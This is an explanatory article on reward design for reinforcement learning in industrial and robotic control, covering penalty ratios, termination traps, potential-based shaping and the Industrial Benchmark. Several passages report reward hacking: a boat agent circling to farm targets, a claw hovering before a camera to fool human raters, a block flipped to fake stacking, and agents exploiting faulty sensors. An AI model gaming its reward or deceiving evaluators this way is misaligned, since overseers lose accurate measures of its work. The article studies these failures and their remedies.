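# Reward design for reinforcement learning in physical industrial systems

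## Rewards, penalties and the exchange rate between them

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error. After each step, a formula called the reward function gives the controller a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the controller to make the total score as high as possible. Engineers have tried RL on conveyors, heating plants, chemical reactors, fusion machines and robot arms that pick goods. In each case, training optimizes only what the formula rewards, so someone has to decide, in numbers, how bad a dropped parcel is compared with a correctly sorted one, or how much saved gas would justify an hour at the wrong temperature.

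Those decisions mostly take the form of penalties, which are negative terms for failures and unwanted actions. A penalty's size relative to the reward for correct work matters much more than its absolute size. This ratio works like an exchange rate. If the reward is +1 for placing a parcel and -10 for dropping one, each drop cancels ten placements.

### A sorting cell

In an invented example, a robot arm beside a conveyor belt puts each parcel into one of four bins. Every three seconds, the controller receives an observation consisting of a camera image of the belt, the position of the arm and a pressure reading from the suction gripper. It responds with an action, which is either to reach for a particular parcel or to wait. It then receives a reward of +1 for a parcel in the right bin, -10 for a dropped parcel or 0 for waiting. The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into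 actions. In most current systems it is a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters.

The training algorithm does not chase the next reward alone. It maximizes the return, the sum of rewards over a run, with later rewards usually counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a placement 69 steps ahead counts about half as much as a placement now. A reward of r at every step, forever, adds up to r/(1 − γ), which is 100r at γ = 0.99.

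Training is divided into episodes. In the sorting cell, an episode starts with a full belt and ends at a jam or after, say, 1,000 steps. The event that ends it is called the termination. After a jam, training software usually counts all future reward as zero. At a time limit, which programmers call truncation, it usually uses an estimate of the reward that would have followed, since the belt would have kept moving.

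At the start the policy is close to random. The arm drops most of what it picks up and occasionally succeeds, and the algorithm makes the actions that preceded higher returns more likely. It also keeps trying some actions at random, because otherwise it would never discover alternatives. A drop enters this procedure only as a reward of -10, without any concept of a drop or of a customer waiting for the parcel.

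The cell's reward is sparse, meaning it arrives only at success or failure. A dense reward also gives the robot credit on most steps for partial progress, such as moving the gripper closer to a parcel. Adding these intermediate rewards, which is called reward shaping, speeds up learning but can also change what the robot learns, unless they take a special form called potential-based shaping.

### Why a plant differs from a game

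Many of the best-known successes of RL are in games, where a lost match does no harm and the next one starts at once. Most RL algorithms need millions of interactions to produce a usable policy, according to the review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), and on real hardware those interactions take time, cause wear and can be unsafe. In the sorting cell, a million steps at three seconds each would take about 35 days without a pause. If even a decent policy jammed the line once in 2,000 steps and an operator needed five minutes to clear each jam, those million steps would include 500 jams and nearly 42 hours of standstill. An untrained policy would jam far more often. Once the policy is decent, the algorithm gets only one example of a jam every 2,000 steps, so it learns about jams slowly.

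*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold et al., 2019) lists much the same difficulties for real systems generally: good simulators are rare, running the system is slow or expensive, samples are limited, and some safety limits should never or almost never be broken. Often the only training data is a fixed log of an earlier controller's behavior.

Engineers respond by training mostly in simulation or on logged data, and both have drawbacks. Schäfer, Krau and colleagues (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Problem Formulation in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a small helicopter-like rig whose motors tilt a beam. They searched for a good problem formulation in simulation, where a bad policy could not crash the beam into its socket, and then trained from scratch on the hardware. Training from scratch on hardware is feasible with a bench rig but much less attractive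 with a factory's heat supply, where engineers usually train in a simulator and transfer the finished policy.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes the transfer of an RL controller from simulation to the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, which has two combined heat and power units, a boiler and heat storage. Over 90 simulated days, the RL controller outperformed the existing rule-based one, with a total reward of -1,345 against -1,839. Over three days on the real plant, it scored worse, with -297 against -95. The measure of shortfall below the target supply temperature there was 3.5 K for RL and 1.1 K for the rules. The exact ratio deserves little weight because the test was short and the starting conditions differed between runs. But the simulator was fairly accurate,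 with accumulated gas and electricity use within 5 or 6% of measurements. A reward function that produces good behavior in a model of that quality may still produce worse behavior on the plant than a few hand-written rules.

Training on logged data avoids the need for a simulator but has its own problems. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that the algorithm must estimate the value of actions that are not in the log and cannot try them to correct a wrong estimate. It is also hard to check the new policy before deployment. The basic method reweights recorded returns by how likely the new policy would have been to take the recorded actions. Most industrial controllers always take the same action in the same situation, so wherever the new policy disagrees with the old one, the weight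 is zero and the log provides no information about the new policy's choice. Logs from a well-run plant also contain very few jams, and a penalty for an event that rarely occurs in the data has little effect, whatever its size.

### The break-even failure probability

Let R be the reward for a correct placement, D the size of the penalty for a drop, and p the probability that an attempt ends in a drop. Waiting earns 0. Ignoring the few attempts that end in the wrong bin, an attempt earns (1 − p)R − pD on average, so it beats waiting only if

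p < R/(R + D).

The right-hand side is the break-even failure probability. For R = 1 and D = 10, it is 1/11, or about 9%. Only the ratio of D to R matters here, so a reward of +10 and a penalty of -100 would give the same break-even probability.

| Penalty for a drop, with +1 for a correct placement | Break-even failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

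Suppose the reward for sorting an item is 1, the penalty for dropping it is 10, and the arm drops 2% of cartons and 15% of limp plastic bags. The expected reward per attempt is 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78 for a carton and 0.85 − 1.50 = −0.65 for a bag, so a perfectly trained robot will sort the cartons and let every bag pass. This is the correct solution to the problem as the designer wrote it, though someone watching the line might think training had failed. If the plant wants the bags sorted at their present drop rate, the penalty must be smaller than R(1 − p)/p, where R is the reward and p is the drop rate. For the bags, this limit is about 5.7.

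The designer can also change the value of the alternative. If the best alternative to an attempt has value v, the attempt is worth making only if p < (R − v)/(R + D). A penalty of 1 for every parcel that leaves the cell unsorted makes v = −1 and doubles the threshold to 18%, so the bags become worth attempting. Conversely, if a carton is always within reach, then v = 0.78 and the threshold drops to 2%, because the three seconds spent on a harder item could be spent on a carton.

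The analysis so far assumes a robot that has finished learning. During training, p is the robot's current failure rate, which starts high. A beginner that drops half of what it picks up earns 0.5 − 5 = −4.5 per attempt on average, while waiting earns 0. The −10 penalty makes a skilled robot sensibly selective, but early in training it can make the algorithm settle on waiting, so the robot never practices enough to drop less.

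### Paying for downtime once

Unlike a drop, which is over in a moment, a jam stops the line. If the line places one item every 3 seconds and a jam stops it for 300 seconds, it loses 100 placements, worth 100 at R = 1. Damaged goods and the operator's time add to the loss. How much of this loss belongs in the penalty depends on an easily overlooked detail of the simulator.

Many simulators clear a jam instantly, so the return doesn't include the five minutes lost, and the penalty has to account for all of it. Suppose the designer leaves the penalty at 10, and a parcel has a 5% chance of jamming the line. An attempt earns 0.95 − 0.50 = +0.45 in the simulator but 0.95 − 5.00 = −4.05 on the real line. The robot would learn to attempt that parcel every time, and the plant would lose an average of about four placements per attempt.

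Other simulators include the stop itself, with no movement and a reward of 0 for 100 steps. The missing placements then lower the return without a penalty. Adding a penalty of 100 counts the loss twice, at about 200 before discounting, and lowers the break-even jam probability from 1% to 0.5%. The robot would then refuse parcels that the plant would gain from handling. At γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the loss from 100 consecutive missed placements to about 63, while a penalty given at the moment of the jam counts in full. A discount factor closer to 1 brings the simulated loss nearer to the plant's actual loss; at 0.999 it is about 95.

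A jam can also end the episode. The algorithm then counts no later reward, so the policy loses everything it would have collected. This loss acts as a hidden penalty that grows as the policy improves. At γ = 0.99, it is about 90 for a policy that averages 0.9 per step, but only 10 for one that averages 0.1.

Which of these accounts fits best depends on what the plant does after a failure. *Improved Exploring Starts by Kernel Density Estimation-Based State-Space Coverage Acceleration* (2021) assumes that breaking a limit triggers an emergency shutdown, which ends the episode and restarts the plant. The Darmstadt heating network keeps running when the storage temperature leaves its permitted range. A rule-based fallback controller takes over, and the RL controller resumes once the temperature is back in range. Lademann and colleagues therefore evaluated performance without termination, although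 the training reward included a cost for ending an episode.

### The termination trap

Designers often add a small penalty per step so that the robot works quickly. Suppose the penalty in the sorting cell is 0.1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and the robot receives no other reward, perhaps because it has not yet made a correct placement. Running forever then gives a return of −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10. If a jam ends the episode with a penalty of 5, jamming the line immediately gives a return of −5, so the best policy under this reward is to jam the line as quickly as possible.

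The robot has an incentive to jam whenever the jam penalty is smaller than the total step penalties it would receive by carrying on. Earning enough from placements removes that incentive, but the robot may discover jamming long before it discovers placing. The incentive also disappears if the episode truly ends within 69 steps anyway, because the remaining step penalties then total less than the jam penalty of 5.

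The sign of a reward normally doesn't matter. In a process that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward changes the value of every policy equally, so the best policy stays the same. Once the policy can influence when the episode ends, the constant can change which policy is best. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, isolates this effect with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. It should keep moving if every step gives +1 and leave immediately if every step gives -1. An algorithm with a built-in bias toward either behavior will do very well on one version and very badly on the other.

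The trap also occurs in robotics. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target between two pillars, with a penalty of 0.05 for each step and 0.2 for a collision, so four further steps carried the same total penalty as a collision. In preliminary runs where collisions ended the episode and the reward lacked the paper's proposed safety term, the policy collapsed to a collision rate of 100%. In the final design, an episode ends only when the arm reaches the target or after 100 steps.

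Traue, Book and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control*, warn that a motor controller with negative rewards may break the motor's limits on purpose to end the episode, and they propose a penalty of −1/(1 − γ). Their rewards lie between −1 and 0, so continuing can never be worth less than this penalty, and ending the episode is never the better choice. For the sorting cell, where the worst step without a drop has a reward of −0.1, the same argument gives a jam penalty of at least 10. That removes the incentive to jam the cell on purpose, but it doesn't account for the 100 placements lost in a real jam, so a penalty of 10 is still too low if the policy earns little.

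Schäfer and colleagues use a termination penalty that shrinks as the run nears its end. Their reward is the negative of the beam's deviation from its target angle. If the beam swings to 90 degrees, the episode stops and the last reward is multiplied by the number of steps remaining. Ending early therefore gives about the same total reward as holding that error for the rest of the run. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) mentions an alternative to a termination penalty, the "alive bonus", which is a small reward for every step that does not end the episode. In the sorting cell, a bonus of 0.2 would raise the total reward for running on from −10 to +10. It would also increase the effective penalty for every jam by 20, which the designer may not have intended.

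Positive rewards can make a policy too averse to termination. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), which studies controllers that learn from the moments when a supervisor steps in, reports that termination alone, with no penalty, makes a policy avoid interventions above all else. When future rewards are positive, losing them acts as a severe penalty even if the formula contains no negative number.

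### Four ways to treat a failure

The simplest method is to subtract a fixed penalty D from the reward at each failure and train as usual. With several kinds of failure, the reward becomes a weighted sum. Bloor and colleagues note that suitable weights are hard to find and that no weight guarantees that the controller respects the limit. A penalty on an event also ignores near misses. In the robot-arm task, the collision penalty was zero whether the arm was one millimeter or ten centimeters from a pillar, so policies cut the corner with a minimum clearance of 9.6 mm and hit the pillars when Hao made them thicker. Raising the collision penalty 25- to 50-fold produced a safety margin in only 1 or 2 of 10 training runs. A penalty for coming within 8 cm of a pillar was more effective, raising the clearance to 47.9 mm but making the path about 19% longer.

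Termination ends the episode at the failure, so the controller loses the rewards it would have earned afterwards. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, prove that this yields the same best policy as an explicit limit on failures, provided that the reward given at termination is low enough to avoid the termination trap. But a robot whose every run stops at the first mistake sees only a small part of its surroundings. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case, in which a simulated four-legged robot had more than 60 limits on quantities such as torques and contact forces. When any violation cut off all future reward, the robot ended training with a reward of zero. *CaT* instead multiplies the rewards from the violation onward by 1 − δ, where δ rises from 0 to 1 with the size of the violation. With this scaling, the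 robot earned a reward of 683 and exceeded its torque limits 0.5% of the time, compared with 593 and 8% for a competing method. The scaling assumes that rewards are positive, because shrinking a negative reward would benefit the controller.

A constraint takes the limit out of the reward function and states it separately. The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. It has a reward rₜ at each step t, a separate cost cₜ (for example 1 for each drop and 0 otherwise), and a budget κ. The task is to find the policy π that

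maximizes J(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to C(π) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ κ,

where E stands for the average over many runs. The Lagrangian method turns this into a single expression with an adjustable weight λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − κ).

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. The policy update increases L, which amounts to ordinary RL with the reward rₜ − λcₜ. Then λ rises if the average cost is over budget and falls, though never below zero, if it is under. In the sorting cell, λ replaces D as the drop penalty, so the break-even drop probability at any moment is R/(R + λ). The designer sets a tolerable amount of dropping, and training adjusts the penalty to try to meet it. If λ settles, its value approximates the shadow price of the limit, which is the rate at which the best achievable reward falls as the limit is tightened.

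The E in front of the cost means that the limit applies to the average over runs. Without discounting, a policy with four clean runs followed by one with ten drops meets a budget of two drops per run. Bloor and colleagues stress that this formulation does not prohibit individual violations, while process plants typically need their limits to hold at every step, in training as well as in operation. The average is probably what matters for dropped parcels, but it is not what matters for the temperature of a reactor. The policy may also break the limit before λ has settled, and Chane-Sane and colleagues report that Lagrangian methods often become unstable because they are sensitive to their settings.

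Blocking unsafe actions can rule out certain failures that a penalty only discourages. An action mask removes forbidden actions from the available choices, while a projection replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. *Assured RL* (2020) illustrates the difference between blocking and penalties in a small maze. A standard learner kept hitting walls even after it had assigned those moves a value of minus infinity, because its random exploration still picked them. A learner that removed each move from its options once the move had proved unsafe soon stopped hitting walls, and it learned the route about as fast.

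The learner in that maze built its mask from experience, so it still had to hit a wall before it could rule out the move. In a plant, engineers usually write the mask in advance, so they must know which actions are forbidden, and the controller needs measurements to determine when. That isn't possible for a grasp that is going to slip, but Lademann and colleagues could mask the "off" command for a combined heat and power unit until it had run for three hours, because the control system tracks the runtime.

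## How shaping rewards produce unintended behaviour

A sparse reward gives the training algorithm little information at first, because if every run fails, all the returns are the same. Suppose the controller in the sorting cell moves the arm's joints directly instead of choosing a parcel to reach for. It has to reach the parcel, grip it, lift it, carry it to the right bin and let go. If an untrained policy completes each of these five stages by luck one time in ten, only one attempt in 100,000 earns a reward. At three seconds per attempt, the first reward would take about three and a half days on average, and one success isn't enough to learn from.

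Shaping adds rewards for the intermediate stages of a task. A robot rewarded for gripping a parcel gets a signal on about one attempt in 100 at first, and once it grips reliably, it will soon discover lifting by chance. However, the algorithm now optimizes a stand-in for the intended result. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems, describes both the benefit and the drawback in the dungeon game NetHack. Winning is so rare that a reward for winning alone gives no usable signal, so researchers commonly train agents on the game score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

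### Fifty lifts and no placement

Suppose a training task involves a single parcel. The episode ends when the parcel is in its bin or after 100 steps. Lifting the parcel takes one step, and so does releasing it, whether over the bin or back onto the belt. The designer gives a reward of +1 for placing the parcel in the bin and, to speed up learning, +0.2 for each lift.

The designer expects the robot to earn 0.2 for lifting the parcel and 1 for placing it, a total of 1.2. But a robot that lifts the parcel and puts it back 50 times earns 10 without ever placing it. The best policy under this reward is to lift the parcel and put it back 49 times, then lift it once more and place it at the last moment, for a total of 11. Discounting doesn't help much. At γ = 0.99, the 50 lifts are still worth about 6.4, more than five times as much as an immediate placement. At that discount factor, the lifting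 bonus has to fall below about 0.02 before immediate placement becomes the best policy, and a bonus that small may do little for learning. The return would look excellent despite this behaviour, so someone has to count the placements to detect the problem.

The loop exists because putting the parcel back lets the agent earn the reward for lifting it again. Dharna and colleagues describe the same pattern in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where the score includes points for hitting targets along the course. The trained agent found a lagoon in which three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20% higher than human players on average. In StarCraft II, agents rewarded for damaging enemy units learned to let the enemies' shields recover so that they could damage them again. In both games, the problem comes from how a reasonable-looking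 reward interacts with something in the environment that resets itself. Industrial plants contain many such things, including buffers that refill and valves that close again.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) give an early example from physical control in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained a controller to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal, two skills it had to learn at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded the controller for riding toward the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters near its starting point. Roughly half of each lap led toward the goal and earned a reward, while the other half incurred no penalty, so the reward function favored circling, as they noted.

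Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with four positions in a row and a reward of 100 for reaching the goal at the end. Every move carries a penalty of 1, and the designer adds a reward of 3 for each move toward the goal. A move forward therefore earns 2 and a move back earns −1, for a net gain of 1. Without discounting, a controller that moves back and forth for long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

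The obvious fix is to subtract 3 for each move in the wrong direction. The round trip then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added the shaping reward.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher the closer the state is to success. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

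F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks.

The reason is visible in the sum of the extra rewards over a run of T steps:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first step contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. The same happens at every later step, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The controller can't change the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

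For the parcel, let the potential be 0.2 while the gripper holds it and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.99, a lift earns 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. Putting the parcel back costs 0.2 one step later, which discounting turns into 0.198, so the round trip earns exactly nothing. A placement also ends the hold, so it earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Lifting and placing the parcel right away is worth 0.198 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.99, the same as without any shaping. The totals are easier to compare without discounting:

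| Policy over 100 steps | Placement reward only | With +0.2 per lift | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift and place at once | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Lift and put back 50 times | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Lift and put back 49 times, then lift and place | 1 | 11 | 1 |

The first and last policies tie here, and any discounting favors the one that places the parcel at once.

A shaping bonus that always cancels out can still help, because the robot gets credit for a lift when it lifts and doesn't have to wait for its first lucky placement to learn that lifting was useful. Klassen's slides show why the bonus doesn't change which action is best, using the standard quantity Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in that state, so the ranking of actions stays the same. The same identity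 holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly the best under the shaped reward is also nearly the best under the original one. This matters because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

The identity also helps in choosing a potential. If Φ(s) equalled the best achievable return from each state, the algorithm could identify the best action from the immediate shaped reward alone. Designers don't know that return in advance, but a rough estimate can be enough. In one of the original test problems, a learner crosses a grid, and each step earns a reward of −1. An attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise the learner moves at random. The remaining distance divided by 0.8 is a decent estimate of the number of steps left, so its negative is a sensible potential. A designer could choose a potential for a parcel the same way, by estimating how many steps remain between each stage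 and the bin.

Ng and colleagues also showed that the form is necessary when the designer knows nothing more about the task, because any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some task. A plain bonus for lifting can still be harmless, for example if the robot has no way to put the parcel back, but the designer is then relying on knowledge of the cell and not on the theorem.

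### Where the guarantee stops

The cancellation depends on the potential being zero when an episode truly ends, which is easy to get wrong in code. If the program keeps the last potential after a jam, a robot that jams the line while holding a parcel keeps the 0.2 it received for the lift. A jam penalty of 10 far outweighs that, but if the potential for a held parcel were 12, the robot would gain about 2 by jamming the line. When a run stops at a time limit, the potential of the last state should stay as it is, because the run would otherwise have continued.

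The theorem also does not cover learning speed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based kind brought only marginal gains in learning speed. However, potential-based terms tolerated changes in their scale much better, which made them easier to tune. An engineer who has to guess the weights of several shaping terms might well value that more than faster learning.

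A potential helps a learner only if the learner reaches states where the potential's value differs. Li and Shi (2026) found this in *RLVP*, using language-model agents and a related kind of progress reward. On mathematical proofs, where partial progress was common, the smaller of their two models reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 rounds of training, compared with 7.0 without the extra reward. On software repair, every early attempt passed zero tests, so the progress measure never changed and gave no signal. Similarly, a potential based on holding a parcel does not help a robot that never grips one.

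Finally, the theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. If the designer sets the penalty for a drop at 1 when the plant loses 10, shaping may only help the robot learn sooner to attempt the limp plastic bags it drops 15% of the time. The dispute over the Industrial Benchmark is likewise about what the original reward should be.

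### The Industrial Benchmark

The Industrial Benchmark is a public simulator that researchers at Siemens and their colleagues built from experience with systems such as gas and wind turbines. They designed it to be as hard to control as real plants without imitating any particular one (Hein, Depeweg and colleagues, 2017, *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*). The controller adjusts three settings, velocity, gain and shift, which each range from 0 to 100. At each step it can change velocity by at most 1, gain by at most 10 and shift by at most about 5.75. A fourth quantity, the setpoint, represents outside conditions such as the load on a power plant or the wind at a turbine. The controller can observe the setpoint but not change it.

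The reward at each step is

r = −c − 3f,

where c is consumption and f is fatigue, or wear. Much of the consumption comes from an operating cost,

θ = exp((2p + 4v + 2.5g)/100),

with p for the setpoint, v for velocity and g for gain. This cost reaches the measured consumption only five to nine steps later. Reducing velocity and gain lowers it but increases fatigue, which starts from a basic value of 30,000/(5v + 100) − 0.01g², with a floor of zero. The simulator multiplies that value by a factor between one third and one, depending on noise and hidden variables that can run away. Shift affects consumption through a separate term. The best policy moves shift up and down in a wave, so the benchmark has no fixed operating point that is optimal.

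Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward flawed. They work at Liveline Technologies, a company that automates manufacturing processes, and they want the controller to bring velocity from 50 to a setpoint of 70. A reward that consists only of costs, they argue, encourages inaction. They also reject the opposite extreme, a reward equal to minus the squared error. It has no penalty for control effort, so in their view it leads to "bang-bang" control, in which the controller keeps slamming from one extreme to the other. Their replacement is

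R = −[((setpoint − output)/10)² + 0.005c + 0.005f].

The reward here penalises an error of 10 as much as 200 units of consumption. The tracking term therefore dominates, and the two physical penalties mostly determine which way of holding the target scores best.

With this reward, Gu and colleagues trained controllers using three RL algorithms (TD3, DDPG and SAC), with 50 runs of 35,000 steps for each algorithm, and scored every trained controller on one 200-step episode. TD3 and DDPG either solved the task or failed outright, depending on the random start of training. One failed TD3 controller drove the output to 100. SAC gave inconsistent results throughout. The best TD3 controller, which scored −204.92, kept pushing gain down and shift up, and used velocity to track the setpoint.

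They then fixed those two actions, gain and shift, and used a PID controller for velocity. PID controllers are standard in industry and react to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. This hybrid scored −203.46, while a PID controller used without setting gain or shift scored −291.56. The hybrid is clearly more attractive for a plant because it matches the best of 50 TD3 runs without the risk of getting a bad one.

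The argument about inaction is much weaker than the one about the hybrid. In the original design, the setpoint is an external condition, like the weather, and the controller doesn't have to make velocity match it. At a setpoint of 70, turning velocity and gain down to 0 cuts the operating cost to about 4 but raises basic fatigue to 300. By the formulas in the design paper, the reward is then −304 at best, leaving out the shift term and noise. Keeping both settings at 50 gives a reward between −165 and −287. A controller that never changes shift also misses the savings from moving it in a wave.

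Gu and colleagues are right on a narrower point. If an engineer wants velocity at 70, the original reward discourages this. Going from 50 to 70 at a gain of 50 raises the operating cost from about 105 to 233, while lower basic fatigue offsets at most 57 of that increase, even at triple weight, so the move lowers the total reward. But the new formula then describes a different task, and calling it a repair of the old one is misleading. Hein and colleagues mention that in some of the industrial projects behind the benchmark, engineers had to adjust the reward until it properly expressed the goal, which seems a better description of what happened here.

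The evidence on violent switching is also thin. Gu and colleagues support their criticism of both rejected rewards with references, not training runs, and the DDPG controller in their own example kept switching violently under the new reward. They blame the algorithm, which tends to overestimate the value of extreme actions. This explanation is plausible, but the better reward was still not enough to stop the switching.

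The design formulas also cast doubt on the paper's claim that TD3 found the best settings. The low gain makes sense, because at a velocity of 70, reducing gain from 50 to 0 cuts the operating cost from 233 to 67 and adds only 25 to basic fatigue. But the shift setting looks like a mistake. Constant upward actions push shift to its limit of 100, whereas a constant shift does best between about 55 and 61 at this setpoint. Hein and colleagues show that a policy that leaves this band and stays outside it ends up with a high penalty. If Gu and colleagues used the original dynamics, a better score was probably available under their own reward.

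### Penalties that teach a controller to do nothing

Even when a system is rewarded for doing the task, inaction can be the best policy if the penalties for trying outweigh that reward, as with the robot that lets every plastic bag pass. In *Solving the Order Batching and Sequencing Problem using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cals, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a controller to release warehouse orders for picking. They set the penalty for an impossible choice at only 0.005, against a final reward of up to 1, because they expected a much larger penalty to produce a controller that acts as little as possible. In the extreme case, where Li and Shi trained language-model agents with penalties and no reward for finishing the task, success fell to zero in every run.

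### Rewards read from sensors and cameras

In the lifting example, the simulator has direct access to whether the gripper holds a parcel. A real cell has to infer this from a camera or pressure reading, and the policy can learn to produce a reading that earns the reward without holding the parcel.

The best-known case comes from a 2017 experiment with a simulated claw, which Dharna and colleagues retell. The researchers had no formula for a good grasp, so they showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which one came closer to the goal. The algorithm inferred a reward from the answers. Because the viewers saw the scene from a single angle, the claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it appeared to grasp the object without touching it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A camera over a sorting bin would have the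 same weakness if the arm could block its view, and adding a second camera might be cheaper than changing the reward formula.

An accurate measurement can also be a poor proxy for the intended task. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, mention a block-stacking task in which the reward depends on the height of a block's bottom face. A robot can raise that face by flipping the block over, without stacking anything. They use the term reward hacking for a policy change that raises the return the training algorithm observes but lowers the return the designer intended. Policies can also exploit errors in simulated contact forces, which matters most in assembly.

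Opryshko and colleagues modified three simulated robots to study faulty sensors. A reaching arm got a one-time bonus of 50 if it stayed in a small region for 15 frames, as if it had found a hidden button. A four-legged robot got a bonus for moving forward under high contact forces, which imitates an overloaded motion sensor. A two-legged runner got one for moving fast with its front end low, which imitates a failing optical sensor. Random movements rarely triggered these bonuses, but a standard TD3 learner found and exploited them.

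The remedy in the paper checks new experience before the controller learns from it. The program first trains a model of the reward, along with an estimate of future returns, on data that contains no exploits. When a later reward differs clearly from the model's prediction, the program makes two copies of the controller. It trains one with the new experience and one without, then runs both and scores them with the current model instead of the sensor. If the copy trained with the new experience scores worse, the program discards that experience and restarts the episode. For example, an arm that learns to stay on the hidden button does not reach for its target, so it scores badly under a model trained only on rewards for reaching.

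In simulation, the method performed about as well on the three robots and four small grid worlds as a learner trained on the true reward, averaged over ten runs per task. Training on the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. A much simpler defense, which froze the reward model after the initial training and skipped the check, did as well in five of the seven tasks. It failed where the model contained errors. In one run with the four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above the achievable maximum while the true performance collapsed.

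Opryshko and colleagues also tried replacing the reward of each suspicious experience with a large penalty, but this worked less well than discarding the experience. The penalized experiences stayed in the training data and taught both copies to avoid the exploit, so comparing the copies no longer revealed which new experiences were dangerous. The result comes from one grid world and concerns only this check, so it is weak evidence about ordinary penalties for drops or jams.

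In a factory, determining what really happened is probably the harder requirement to meet. Most of the tests used the simulator's true dynamics to score the two copies. In one grid world, stepping into a bucket made every plant look watered, and the method avoided this behaviour only when its model tracked the plants' real state. A factory would need an accurate simulator or an independent measurement to establish the real state of its process.

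The initial data also has to be clean. Random movements were enough for the robots because they almost never set off the faulty sensors, but the grid worlds needed a separate version without the exploit. And the method can't detect a shaping mistake that the reward model has already learned. For example, a reward model trained on data in which every lift earned 0.2 would not flag the fifty lifts. Opryshko and colleagues give the boat race as another example and recommend potential-based shaping alongside their check.

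## Dropped and toppled goods in robotic picking and stacking

Researchers who train robots to handle objects often put a fixed penalty on drops. Published penalties range from 5 to 10,000, but the reward scales differ.

### A robot hand that turns a block

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block on its palm to a target orientation. Each time the block reached its target, the program set a new one, until the hand dropped the block. The hand received a reward of 5 for each target reached and a penalty of 20 for a drop. The reward at every step also included the reduction in the angle between the block and its target, so rocking the block back and forth earned nothing overall.

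With a reward of 5 and a penalty of 20, the break-even failure probability is 5/25, or 20%. The progress reward raises this somewhat. If the angle is in radians, a half turn earns another 3.1, and the break-even probability for that target rises to about 29%.

However, a drop also ends the run, so a hand skilled enough to reach 20 more targets would lose at least 100 points of future reward, before discounting. Training should therefore favor slow, safe turns over quick, risky ones. The explicit penalty of 20 probably mattered most early in training, when the hand would have reached few more targets anyway. This is a guess, because Andrychowicz and colleagues did not report runs with other penalties.

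In simulation, the trained hand reached a median of 50 targets in a row, the maximum allowed. The physical hand reached a median of 13 over ten trials, which ranged from 1 to 50. It reached 188 targets in total and dropped the block at most nine times, which is under 5% of attempts and well below break-even.

Those results came from a simulator that varied friction, masses and other physical properties between episodes and added delays and small random forces. A policy trained with the same reward formula but none of these variations reached only 11 targets in ten physical trials. If every trial ended in a drop, its score from targets and drops was 55 − 200 = −145. The penalty in training applies only to simulated drops, so a policy can avoid nearly all of those and still drop the real block.

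The physical hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist downward. When Andrychowicz and colleagues locked that joint and retrained the policy, without changing the drop penalty, the median rose from 13 to 28.5. The size of the gain is uncertain because they measured the two versions at different times on a robot that kept breaking.

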